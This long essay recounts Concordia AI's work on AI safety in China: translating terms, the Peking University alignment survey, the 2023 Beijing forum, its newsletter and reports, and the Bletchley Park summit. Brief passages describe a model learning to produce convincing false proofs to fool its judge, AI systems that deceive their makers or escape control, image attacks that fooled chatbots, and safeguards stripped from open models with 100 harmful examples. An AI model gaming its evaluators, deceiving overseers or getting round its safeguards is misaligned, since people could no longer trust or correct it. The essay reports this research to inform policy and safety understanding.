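Translators needed terms that Chinese readers would understand and other writers might adopt. "Alignment" became 对齐 (*duiqi*), the ordinary word for lining things up, such as text on a page. It keeps the English metaphor and sounds neutral and technical, so a reader can move easily between papers in the two languages. It is as vague as the English because it doesn't specify what the machine should line up with. The longer term 价值对齐, "value alignment", specifies values but narrows the idea. An engineer who only wants a program to follow its user's instructions may not think of that as a matter of values.

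"AI safety" was easier to translate into Chinese, but the Chinese term was harder to translate back. 人工智能安全 uses *anquan*, a familiar word that officials already treated as important, so a Chinese scientist could raise loss of control under a heading the government accepted. In English, however, *anquan* sometimes became "security". Huang and Gao's article appeared as "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". An alignment researcher who saw only the title might have thought the paper was about hacking, although much of it concerned alignment. Wallstreetcn's English report on the Yao and Russell dialogue likewise gives the theme as "AI security and alignment".

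"Existential risk" was the hardest term to translate. The early candidate 生存危机, which Todd and Tse had thought too close to the title of a computer game, literally means "survival crisis", but a crisis is already happening, while a risk may never materialize. Replacing 危机 with 风险 gives "survival risk", which is more accurate but still leaves out futures in which people survive with their prospects permanently ruined. Another option, 存在风险, is closer to the English word for word. However, it is also an everyday phrase meaning "there is a risk", so readers could miss that it is a technical term. The title of *The Precipice* was easier to translate, since 危崖, "perilous cliff", keeps Ord's image.

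### From Chinese into English

Before 2023, less writing on advanced AI was translated from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese, though there was more than many Western readers knew. Official bodies produced some of the translations themselves. Zeng Yi worked on both the Chinese and the English versions of the science ministry committee's 2019 principles, according to *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*.

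The Beijing principles that Zeng drafted also came out in both languages. *Beijing's AI Principles* (2019) compared the two versions and found some mistranslations but no other significant difference. It took the English text as a sign that the drafters wanted an international audience, but suggested that the general wording might mean they had not put much effort into it.

Jeffrey Ding translated less official writing in his weekly newsletter. He devoted one issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher whose warning Tse quoted in Puerto Rico. Even here, the title introduced Zhao by comparing him to a Western thinker.

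Zeng made the opposite comparison for foreign audiences. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a set of English slides from November 2020, listed Berkeley's "human-compatible AI" as one of several schools of thought. Zeng's diagram ranged from views centred on humans to views centred on ecology or the cosmos, and included "harmonious AI", which aims at the best symbiosis between people and machines. Russell had offered human-compatible AI as a replacement for the standard way of building AI, but Zeng presented it as only one option, and perhaps one too centred on humans.

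Concordia AI also introduced some Chinese writing to audiences abroad before it started an English newsletter in 2023. In a February 2022 talk, its analyst told a mostly Western audience about Huang and Gao's article, including their complaint that China paid too little attention to AGI safety. Such summaries were needed, as Gates's reading list had put the article, under its English title, among works translated into Chinese, although it was originally written in Chinese.

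The imbalance continued after 2023. In May 2024, Bit Wise wrote in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that several Chinese outlets would quickly translate any interview with Russell or Bengio, while English-speaking readers seldom engaged with Chinese public intellectuals' views on governing AI.

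## Work with Chinese researchers, companies and officials

Concordia AI's direct dealings with researchers, companies and officials are harder to trace than its translations and lectures, because most took place in private and Concordia AI is often the only source for them. The fullest evidence comes from 2023, when it co-hosted a forum in Beijing and its staff helped write a long survey of alignment research.

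### Workshops and a fellowship

Some of Tse's contact with technical researchers came through academic workshops. SCAI lists him as a former programme committee member for AI safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, and at ICFEM, a smaller conference on formal methods. Formal methods use mathematics to check that software does what its designers specified.

Programme committees review submitted papers and recommend which to accept, so Tse would have seen new safety research early and had a reason to correspond with the researchers. But committee members usually serve as individuals. SCAI also does not list the years, so some of this work may predate Concordia AI. There is no record of a Chinese collaboration resulting from it.

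For students, Concordia AI ran what it calls the first AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship in China, after its 2022 lecture series or perhaps alongside it. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, mentions the fellowship in one line, with no date, host university, curriculum or number of fellows. In this field, a "fellowship" can be anything from a reading group that meets for a few weeks to a paid research post. The report also omits how many fellows later worked on safety, which is the best test of such a programme.

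### The alignment survey

The best-documented product of Concordia AI's research ties is *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the whole field that appeared on 30 October 2023. It was written for beginners as well as specialists and has an accompanying website with tutorials and reading lists. A version dated February 2024 has 24 authors, 16 of them at Peking University. They include Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI; Zhu Song-Chun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence; and Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University.

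In *AI Safety in China #4*, Concordia AI said the survey's authors included three of its own people (Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Yawen Duan) and its remote affiliate, Zhonghao He. The survey's author list does not show their connection to Concordia AI. It lists Duan and He under the University of Cambridge and gives no affiliation for Tse or Ng.

Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a cycle with two halves. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet requirements, which are concrete and measurable descriptions of how it should behave. Backward alignment consists of checking the system and governing its use. People use what they learn from this to revise the requirements for the next round of training. Despite its name, backward alignment goes on throughout a system's life, even before training.

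Forward alignment includes learning from feedback. In the usual method, people compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. This method depends on people's ability to recognise a good answer. Ji and colleagues imagine a system that must prove or refute a mathematical hypothesis for a judge who can be fooled by a clever false proof. If the system learns from the judge's verdicts, it may learn to write convincing proofs instead of sound ones.

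Forward alignment also has to deal with distribution shift, which occurs when a system encounters situations unlike those in its training. In the video game CoinRun, a trained program often ran to the end of the level even after researchers had moved the coin. OpenAI's boat-racing program had failed because its makers rewarded the wrong thing, but the CoinRun program could learn the wrong goal even with the right reward, because the coin had always been at the end of the level during training.

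Backward alignment has two parts, assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a trained system, for example by testing it for dangerous abilities, studying its internal workings, or trying to make it misbehave (red teaming). Governance means making and enforcing rules, which may come from governments, developers, or outside bodies such as auditors. Ji and colleagues include governance because tests alone cannot reproduce the complications of real use.

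Ji and colleagues also give four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Chinese safety researchers worked mainly on robustness and interpretability, so under this scheme many of them were already doing alignment research. This was a good way to widen the field, but it also means that a rise in "alignment" papers need not reflect more concern about losing control of AI. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of alignment are open to debate and call their broad definition an explicit choice.

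The paper does not specify who wrote which part. It marks four authors as equal contributors, all from Peking University and none with a known tie to Concordia AI. The governance chapter, which is closest to Concordia AI's work, covers international agreements, outside audits, and whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and modify. Concordia AI also co-wrote a report on the question of releasing models. A later passage discusses questions from the Singapore conference to which Tse contributed in December 2023. Tse and Ng may well have worked on these parts, but the only evidence is the subject matter.

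Concordia AI may also have helped to find reviewers. David Krueger, who had lectured in its 2022 series, is the first of eight people whom Ji and colleagues thank for comments. However, Krueger was at Cambridge, like Duan and He, so the connection is at least as likely to have come through the university.

Other Chinese scientists were writing similar surveys without any known help from Concordia AI. Xiong Deyi's group at Tianjin University released one on the alignment of large language models on 26 September, more than a month before the Peking University survey, and another on evaluating such models on 30 October. Gao had been writing about the risks of AGI since 2021. Concordia AI's staff probably improved the Peking University survey, but someone in China would almost certainly have written a similar one in 2023 without them.

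### The Beijing forum and other meetings

Concordia AI's most prominent known event of the period was a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment in June 2023, which it says it co-hosted at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) previewed the programme for 10 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI was scheduled to give his first speech to a Chinese audience, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was scheduled to give the closing speech. The programme also included a dialogue between Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao on "AI security and alignment", so it was almost certainly for the forum that Concordia AI describes.

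The wider conference took place partly online, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 AI scholars and practitioners took part and that risks and ethics were a particular focus. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who would represent China at Bletchley Park that November, spoke at the opening ceremony. China Policy's account confirms the event's importance but does not mention Concordia AI.

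It is unclear what Concordia AI contributed as co-host. It had some useful contacts, since Max Tegmark, who also spoke at the conference, had lectured in its series, and Tse had consulted for OpenAI. But BAAI had little need for introductions to the Western field, because its head, Huang Tiejun, and its chairperson already had contacts there. Its conference was also well known enough to be nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's most-watched television show. A small organisation could have made more difference by persuading BAAI to give alignment a whole day, or by planning the sessions.

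Altman told the audience that solving alignment for advanced AI would require the best minds from around the world (The Diplomat, 2024). This was an invitation to Chinese researchers, but there is no record of the forum leading to a joint project or a company commitment. At the same conference where speakers discussed the dangers of advanced AI, the host, BAAI, released WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models for producing text and images.

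On 29 October, Tse moderated a session on AI-generated content at a forum on economic development and security. The Boao Forum for Asia, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in southern China, ran the event. Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presided. At the event, Concordia AI released a Chinese report on the risks of large models, which suggests that it wanted to reach lawyers and officials as well as computer scientists.

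Tse had been calling for unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts since 2019, but Concordia AI is not known to have helped organise any before October 2023. Four prominent scientists convened talks at Ditchley Park that month, and the American research group FAR.AI lists itself as a co-organiser in *What's New at FAR.AI*. A later biography, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, states that Ng manages Concordia AI's engagement with such dialogues, which could mean organising them, advising the organisers or only attending.

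There was room for an organisation that knew the scientists. Concordia AI later counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Most participants in the eight dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, with fewer scientists and company representatives.

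### Advice to companies and officials

Concordia AI says that it advises on AI safety policy in China, but it has not named a Chinese company or official that it advised before October 2023, or described the advice. The Bush China Foundation writes in its profile of Tse that he has advised some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks, but it does not name them either. His known work for OpenAI came before he founded Concordia AI. Consultants often promise confidentiality, so the lack of names is not suspicious, but it means outsiders cannot check whether any client changed its behaviour.

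Tse was more specific in 2025, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia AI consulted for government bodies, took part in national standards committees and helped AI companies write safety frameworks. His main example was a framework for managing severe risks, which Concordia AI had recently written with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre. GovAI's current profile of Tse also lists advisory posts with the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a national think tank for science and technology. Both accounts date from after 2023, so they don't show that he had similar access then.

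Concordia AI's closest thing to an official advisory role in the early period was with China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Four government departments oversee this association, whose leading members include companies and research institutes. On 27 September 2023 the alliance announced that it would set up a committee on safety and security governance, partly to bring industry's views into policy. By May 2024 Concordia AI was the committee's deputy chief expert, though it may have received the title after October 2023.

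The committee later published a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Most of the tests concerned forbidden content and data security, but some checked for signs that a model would appeal for rights or show "anti-humanity tendencies". It is unclear whether Concordia AI argued for those questions or thought them a poor way to test for loss of control. Concordia AI described the benchmark in its 2024 report but did not claim to have contributed to it.

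In October 2023 the alliance also began a project called "Deep Alignment" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry. The alliance described aligning AI with human values as "increasingly urgent" and planned tools to test models and a practical guide for companies. In 2018 CAICT had not included loss of control among its six classes of AI risk. In its November 2023 paper on governing large models, CAICT acknowledged that losing control of them could lead to catastrophe, but gave more space to information security.

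Concordia AI wanted this kind of change, and CAICT's advice reaches the government. But Concordia AI does not claim credit for the change, and CAICT had many other reasons to reconsider its views in 2023.

Tse may have reached other policy specialists through *Global Perspective on AI Governance*, the book he co-edited for Tongji University Press. Editing it would have given him a good reason to approach possible contributors, and being published by a Chinese university press would have given the book some standing with academics. However, the profiles that list it don't include its publication date, contributors or sales, and no known policy drew on it.

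### The field in 2023

If Concordia AI was helping to build a field, one would expect more safety papers, jobs and courses by 2023, and firmer promises from companies. Much of the available data comes from Concordia AI, which had an interest in showing that Chinese safety work was growing.

Its count of papers is the most informative measure. Researchers in China published an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety from April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The count includes only research on large models and on AI used in science, so it misses much of the older Chinese work on robustness. It also begins four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't measure what changed during Concordia AI's first three years.

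In October 2023 Concordia AI listed 13 key Chinese research groups in the field. For the next edition it required each group to have a senior researcher with at least three recent papers on frontier safety, and the number fell to 11. It dropped five groups that had published too little relevant work, combined two at Tsinghua into a single entry, and added four new groups. Yang's group at Peking University, which had written the survey with Concordia AI's staff, stayed on the list.

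There is no good count of the people who worked on AI safety in China that year. Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, said in December 2023 that nearly 20 per cent of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI could not verify this, and work on ethics might include a good deal of content moderation. There are also no enrolment figures for comparing Concordia AI's lectures and fellowship with Microsoft Research Asia's lectures and the survey's online tutorials.

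Chinese companies had changed least. By October 2023, some leading American developers had made commitments on red teaming and watermarks for AI-generated content, and had formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Chinese companies preferred general statements about ethics. Ng told Carnegie Council in 2024 that they had taken a more passive approach to frontier risks than Western companies, while state-affiliated industry associations were much more active.

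Concordia AI knew of no major report by a Chinese AI developer on frontier risks until Alibaba and Tencent published theirs in December 2023 and January 2024. Its judgement is fairly credible because it advises companies for a fee and so has little reason to understate what they have done.

ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative explanation for the growth that did occur. Ng herself said that discussion of frontier safety took off after its release. Before then, few Chinese experts had discussed the subject, and some Chinese media had mocked it as "AI threat theory". *ICLR 2023 Social Event Proposal* (2023), the announcement of a social event on safe AI planned for an international machine-learning conference in May 2023, also began with the public attention ChatGPT and GPT-4 had attracted.

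The new chatbots also created a commercial need for some kinds of alignment. By early 2024 China had more than 200 large models, and their makers had to make them follow instructions and avoid forbidden content. A draft standard of October 2023 would have required companies to ask a model 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. An engineer could write a useful paper on training a model to pass such a test without being concerned about AGI.

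In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI and to preventing its risks. Scientists who wanted to study those risks could then cite the country's top leaders, who carried far more weight than a small social enterprise like Concordia.

These causes explain the timing of the growth better than its content. BAAI gave a day to alignment, and the Peking University survey discussed AI systems that deceive their makers or escape their control, although Chinese institutions could have responded to ChatGPT by studying only censorship and reliability. Concordia AI had a part in both the alignment day and the survey, after two years of preparing translations and finding speakers. But Huang, Gao and Yao had taken an interest in these questions before ChatGPT, and they had the standing to put the questions on the agenda themselves. BAAI's planning documents for the June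 forum, if they ever became public, would be better evidence of Concordia AI's influence than any count of papers.

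## The newsletter and reports of 2023

Concordia AI published its work for foreign readers, so that work is easier to trace than its work inside China. Between August and October 2023, it started an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and released a long English report on the same subject. Six days after the report, it released a report in Chinese on the risks of large models.

Tse explained the purpose of the English report to Carnegie Council in May 2024, saying that Chinese specialists followed the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's alignment research every day, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about Chinese work. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng added that after ChatGPT's release some influential people had described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the technology's risks. Concordia AI thought they were wrong and hoped that better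 information would make cooperation easier. Its English publications therefore argue a case as well as report news.

### A newsletter for foreign readers

The first issue of *AI Safety in China* probably came out in late August 2023. Its latest news is from 15 August, and the fourth issue covers news from 20 September onward. A late August start would allow for the two issues in between at the planned rate of one every two weeks. Concordia AI soon fell behind that schedule. It postponed the fourth issue to finish the English report, and by the nineteenth, in April 2025, it had averaged about one issue a month. The newsletter was still running in October 2026.

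In the first issue, Concordia AI promised to cover China's part in reducing the risks of AI, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". Each issue opens with a few key points and then covers international governance, Chinese policy and technical research. The fourth issue also had a section on what Chinese experts had said about risk. The writers clearly had foreign readers in mind, though they did not say so. They explained which ministry regulates telecoms, put Chinese surnames in capitals, and linked to English versions of speeches where they existed.

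A copy of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) advertises "over 1,000 subscribers". The newsletter presumably had fewer in 2023, though no figure is available for that year. A specialist newsletter can matter with few readers if they include the right officials and researchers, but Concordia AI has not described who subscribed.

The first issue also pointed readers to translations. Concordia AI had set up a website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, with English versions of writings on AI risk by Zeng Yi and other prominent Chinese thinkers. It had also led the translation of a draft AI law for Stanford University's DigiChina project. The draft would have required companies to get permits for the riskiest AI products, and one condition for a permit was that the company could prevent a loss of control.

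Concordia AI introduced the draft in its newsletter under the heading "First preview of China's AI Law released". Below the heading, it explained that a group of non-governmental experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had written the draft and that a government body would draft the real law. It added in a footnote that the academy was not generally thought to be a key influence on AI policy. The item was accurate as a whole, but anyone who skimmed the headings would have thought that China was much closer to a law on frontier risks than it was. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts.

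### From a draft standard to frontier risk

Most policy items in the newsletter have three parts: the background, the content of the new document, and its "implications". One example is an item in *AI Safety in China #4* on a draft standard for chatbots.

On 11 October 2023 China's national committee for information security standards, known as TC260, published a draft on the "basic security requirements" for generative AI. Companies would follow it when reviewing their models, and would need such a review to register with the regulators.

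The second part describes the requirements. An appendix listed 31 kinds of problem in five categories:

- content that violates "socialist core values"
- discriminatory content
- breaches of commercial rules
- violations of other people's rights
- failures to meet the needs of particular services

Besides running the 1,000-question test, a company would have to check 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable.

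The writers interpreted the draft under "implications". They conceded that it dealt with content control, discrimination and privacy, not frontier safety. They reasonably inferred from the tests that Chinese regulators were thinking seriously about how to evaluate models. They also suggested that policymakers could later apply the same principles to frontier risks if they "deem it necessary".

That last step is much weaker. The draft allowed a model to fail one test question in ten, which may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers but would be far too lax for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for that would require different questions, specialists to judge the answers and a stricter pass mark. Regulators would already have a register and the habit of demanding tests, but they would still have most of the technical work to do.

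Later events support both the hope and the doubt. China Media Project examined standards due to take effect in November 2025 and concluded that the Chinese authorities still saw AI safety as a Party-led project that "puts political security first". In September 2026, however, Concordia AI headlined an issue of its newsletter with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. The regulators had moved in the direction the newsletter suggested, but it took almost three years.

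The newsletter's writers often suggested that existing or planned Chinese measures and institutions could later help with AI safety. In their first issue, they noted that China's new rules on generative AI did not address extreme risks but thought the existing registration system could help to manage them in future. In the fourth, they suggested that ethics reviews of research might become an important safety tool, and that companies could use an industry alliance to agree on common commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, from November 2023, said that a planned testing centre in Shanghai "could be a precursor" to a national institution. By 2025 China had a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, though the title of the paper by Singer and colleagues credits it to some of the country's top AI thinkers.

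Each of these suggestions is careful, but together they lean toward optimism, because the writers spent more time on how a Chinese policy might come to cover frontier risks than on how it might fail to. At other times they were less hopeful. After a Chinese diplomat told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button", they cautioned that it remained to be seen whether China's government, or any other, would act. In *AI Safety in China #24*, they noted that the official accounts of a major internet conference barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, not yet the top leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

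Sometimes the writers used the "implications" to make recommendations. In November 2023, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The writers noted in the fifth issue that the timing and agenda were still unknown, then listed subjects that "we believe" the two sides should discuss, including a larger share of research funding for safety. The phrase marked the list as opinion, but it appeared in the paragraph where readers expected analysis of the news.

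The technical items in the fourth issue are plainer, and most have no "implications". In one, Tsinghua researchers altered images to fool chatbots that can interpret pictures. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Baidu's ERNIE Bot, 45 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 22 per cent against Google's Bard. In another, a team that included Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University removed the safeguards from several openly released models, using only 100 harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor. Both results were unflattering to Chinese developers, whose models were among those that failed, but they were also good evidence that researchers in China were doing serious safety work.

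### The English report

*State of AI Safety in China* came out on 23 October 2023. Tse told Carnegie Council that his staff had expected to write about 50 pages and ended up with more than 150. They knew of no earlier attempt to describe the whole field in China for foreign readers. The timing mattered to them because British experts and officials had debated that summer whether to invite China to the Bletchley Park summit, and Concordia AI had publicly argued for an invitation.

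The report defined safety narrowly. Ng explained that the staff had concentrated on risks from frontier AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These risks included large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks, the misuse of synthetic biology and, in the longer term, systems that escape human control. The staff left out unemployment and military uses. This scope matched the focus of the coming summit but excluded much of what Chinese officials meant by *anquan*.

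The six sections found activity almost everywhere, and a gap beside most of it:

| Subject | What Concordia AI found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese policy | A register of algorithms, security reviews, and ethics reviews still under construction | Any use of these tools against frontier risks |
| International policy | Official interest in human control of AI and in preventing misuse by extremists | A forum that suited everyone, since China preferred the United Nations |
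| Technical research | At least 13 notable groups, with internationally recognised work on robustness | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Experts' views | Frontier risk as a common topic of debate in 2023 | Much discussion before 2020 |
| Companies | General ethics principles from 2018 onwards, and some alignment training for chatbots | Principles written for frontier models |
| Public opinion | Weak signs that people expected more benefit than harm | Recent surveys with precise questions |

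The right-hand column makes the report more credible. An organisation that only wanted to make China look good would not have written that companies were passive, or that their public tests dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic language. On public opinion, Concordia AI cited a survey in which both the public and AI scholars thought AGI posed existential risks but still wanted China to develop it. Concordia AI took this to mean that respondents thought the risks were controllable, and said the evidence was poor.

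According to the report, only a few leading scientists were worried in 2016. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 prompted more academics to speak about frontier risks, but still too few for either of China's two main AI conferences to hold a session on the subject. By 2023, several Chinese experts had signed international open letters on the dangers of advanced AI, and participants at two major events in Beijing had discussed these dangers in depth.

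One of those events was BAAI's annual conference, where senior Chinese scientists spoke at a forum on safety and alignment. Concordia AI had helped to organise the forum, so it was weaker evidence of a spontaneous change in Chinese opinion than the report's summary suggests. The newsletter had disclosed this role, but the summary did not mention it. Sixth Tone later cited that day's speeches as a sign of industry concern, also without mentioning Concordia AI's role.

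Similarly, that December Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier AI at a conference organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and later recommended the discussions to foreign readers as "valuable for understanding Chinese thinking". A session's chair usually has some say in its subject and speakers, so the discussion partly reflected Concordia AI's own priorities.

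### Documents and experts

Ng described the report's sources as Chinese documents, speeches and surveys. Concordia AI cited official papers by section number, so a specialist could check its reading of them. It sometimes relied heavily on a short passage, as two examples show.

A 2018 white paper on AI standards required regulation and assessment of systems that directly affect human life and may threaten people. Concordia AI thought this suggested "a broad threat perception". It may have, but the wording would also cover a self-driving car with faulty brakes. A stronger example is a 2019 TC260 white paper, which warned that "autonomy" in algorithms could lead to "self-improvement", which is close to what researchers fear about AGI. But both examples were single passages in broad official papers.

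The choice of experts has a related weakness. Concordia AI gave most attention to senior scientists and policy advisers, such as Gao Wen and Xue Lan, which is sensible because officials in China listen to such people. But Ng said that her team had looked for material about frontier risks, and a scientist who thought AGI was a distraction would have had less reason to produce any. This method can show that some very influential people were worried, but not how many of their colleagues agreed or whether they spoke for China more widely.

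Concordia AI also consulted experts and supporters in China before publication to make sure that the text was complete and, in Tse's words, "in line with their understanding". These reviewers would have caught factual errors that foreign reviewers would miss. They may also have discouraged criticism, since Concordia AI needed the goodwill of some of the institutions it was describing. Tse did not say who the reviewers were or what they changed.

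Concordia AI did try to convey one idea in Chinese terms. Several of the experts had used the phrase "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which in Chinese politics means preparing for the worst outcome and deciding in advance what must not happen. Concordia AI compared it to the precautionary principle in European policy and called it a distinctive Chinese contribution to the debate. The phrase could be useful to foreign readers because a Chinese official who had never heard of alignment would know it and could accept a limit on dangerous AI as an example of it.

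### The Chinese report

On 29 October Concordia AI released a report in Chinese, which it called *Frontier Large Model Risks, Safety and Governance* in English, at the Boao Forum event where Tse moderated a session. Because Concordia AI released two reports in two languages within a week, comparing them is an unusually direct way to test whether it told both audiences the same thing.

If it did, the Chinese report should have warned readers plainly about loss of control and the misuse of powerful models, and been as frank as the English one about the weaknesses of Chinese companies and regulators. If the Chinese report focused on forbidden content and data leaks instead, and only the English one covered catastrophic risks, then Concordia AI was telling each side what it wanted to hear.

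The fourth issue of the newsletter does not settle this, because its one sentence on the Chinese report gives the title and the occasion but none of the findings. The title puts risks first and uses the word "frontier", so the subject was probably much the same. But it also suggests that the Chinese report was a guide to a technology and its dangers, whereas the English report was a guide to a country.

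The two reports could therefore cite different people without contradicting each other. A survey of Chinese safety work has to rely on Chinese sources, and an introduction to frontier risks for Chinese readers would naturally draw on Western research, because much of the field began in the West. Differences in the recommendations would be more informative. The English summary contains few recommendations apart from choosing the right forum for talks with China and doing more research on the subject. It reports that Chinese companies mostly tested for truthfulness and toxic content but does not recommend that they test for anything else. If the Chinese report did recommend broader testing, Concordia AI was taking its criticism to the people who could act on it.

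The other evidence suggests that Concordia AI was consistent across the two languages. The June forum had the same title in both (AI安全与对齐, "AI safety and alignment"), and its Chinese audience heard Geoffrey Hinton explain how hard it would be to control a superintelligence. Tse also said that Concordia AI had published an article in Chinese about the English report, and that many of its Chinese colleagues and collaborators had appreciated the effort. An organisation that wanted to hide its English work from Chinese readers is unlikely to have drawn their attention to it, although the article may have left out awkward findings.

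### Reception

Most of what is known about the English report's reception comes from Concordia AI. It wrote in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* that it had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition. They included two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as well as Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. Tse also shared the report with other guests at Bletchley Park. This was impressive access for a small organisation in Beijing and suggests that these groups lacked the information in the report. None of them is known to have changed a policy or a research plan as a result.

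Concordia AI also listed coverage by Politico and Sixth Tone and a recommendation from Jeffrey Ding. Ding's recommendation is probably the most meaningful, because he could judge the Chinese sources for himself.

In a January 2024 opinion article in Sixth Tone, a journalist cited Concordia AI's finding that local governments had begun to include safety in their plans for large models. Beijing's plan mattered most, because almost half of China's large language models came from the city and its policies might become national ones. The journalist also cited the finding that the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research. Ding independently supported the general picture. He saw "substantial progress" over the previous few years and credited laboratories and researchers as well as policymakers.

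No China specialist is known to have published a detailed criticism of the report's methods. Specialists may have found them sound, or few people may have had the time and known enough Chinese to check 160 pages. The closest thing to a criticism is Ding's more general warning, in the same article, that *anquan* is ambiguous in Chinese policy documents. A careless reader could count rules against hacking or banned content as evidence of official concern about frontier AI.

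In August 2024, Sheehan qualified the report's main conclusion. He agreed that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but stressed that it remained tied to geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology. Concordia AI also acknowledged motives other than safety. Ng told Carnegie Council that the government valued AI for economic growth and wanted social stability, and she presented "genuine concern about AI safety" as a third factor that people often overlooked. She and Sheehan differed mainly in emphasis, but the difference would matter to a diplomat deciding how far to trust a Chinese promise.

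The 2024 edition dealt with Ding's problem more explicitly, although Concordia AI did not present this as a reply to him. It left out most security topics and used "safety/security" wherever the Chinese was ambiguous. Concordia AI also drew its stricter list of research groups from a public database of papers and counted a paper towards a group only if one of the group's researchers was among the last two or three authors, who are usually the senior ones.

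## Concordia AI at the Bletchley Park summit

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day they held eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do about them. On the second day, political leaders and their deputies met AI developers and some representatives of civil society.

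### The declaration

On the first day, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint statement with the European Union, published in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The statement briefly covers familiar problems such as bias and privacy, then turns to frontier AI, where it distinguishes deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

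They made four main commitments:

- to identify the risks they had in common and study them scientifically
- to develop their own policies for those risks, including safety tests and more openness from developers
- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024

The declaration has no targets or penalties and allows each country's approach to differ with its "national circumstances", so a government could sign it without changing its laws.

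The wording still mattered to an organisation like Concordia AI. The passages Tse quoted from Chinese leaders in 2019 did not mention AGI, but the Chinese government had now agreed to a text that mentioned alignment and problems of control.

China took part in only some of the summit's meetings. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as attending a second-day meeting about testing new models. The list does not include China or any Chinese company.

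### Who came from China

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees updated the day before the summit, includes Concordia AI among 46 organisations under "Academia and civil society". The list gives only the names of organisations, but Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, identifies Tse as the organisation's representative and Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui as the Chinese government's.

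| Participant | Capacity | Known part in the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, with a delegation | Chinese government | Spoke at the opening session; China agreed to the declaration |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Academia | Zeng Yi chaired a roundtable |
| Alibaba | Industry | Not known |
| Tencent | Industry | Not known |
| Concordia AI (Brian Tse) | Civil society | Tse gave other guests its English report |

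Concordia AI described the participants in the last four rows as non-governmental. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so the term fits it only loosely, though the British list also treats it as an academic body. Concordia AI was the only Chinese participant that was neither part of the state nor a large technology company.

Wu used his speech to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. He said people should keep control of AI and developing countries should have more say in its global governance. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* adds that the delegation planned bilateral talks and spoke of building "a community with a shared future", the slogan Tse had borrowed for the title of his 2019 talk.

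Some of Wu's speech was less conciliatory. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that Wu defended the open release of AI models, a practice that benefits China. Drexel also took Wu's statement that all nations have a right to develop and use AI as a reference to American limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened that October.

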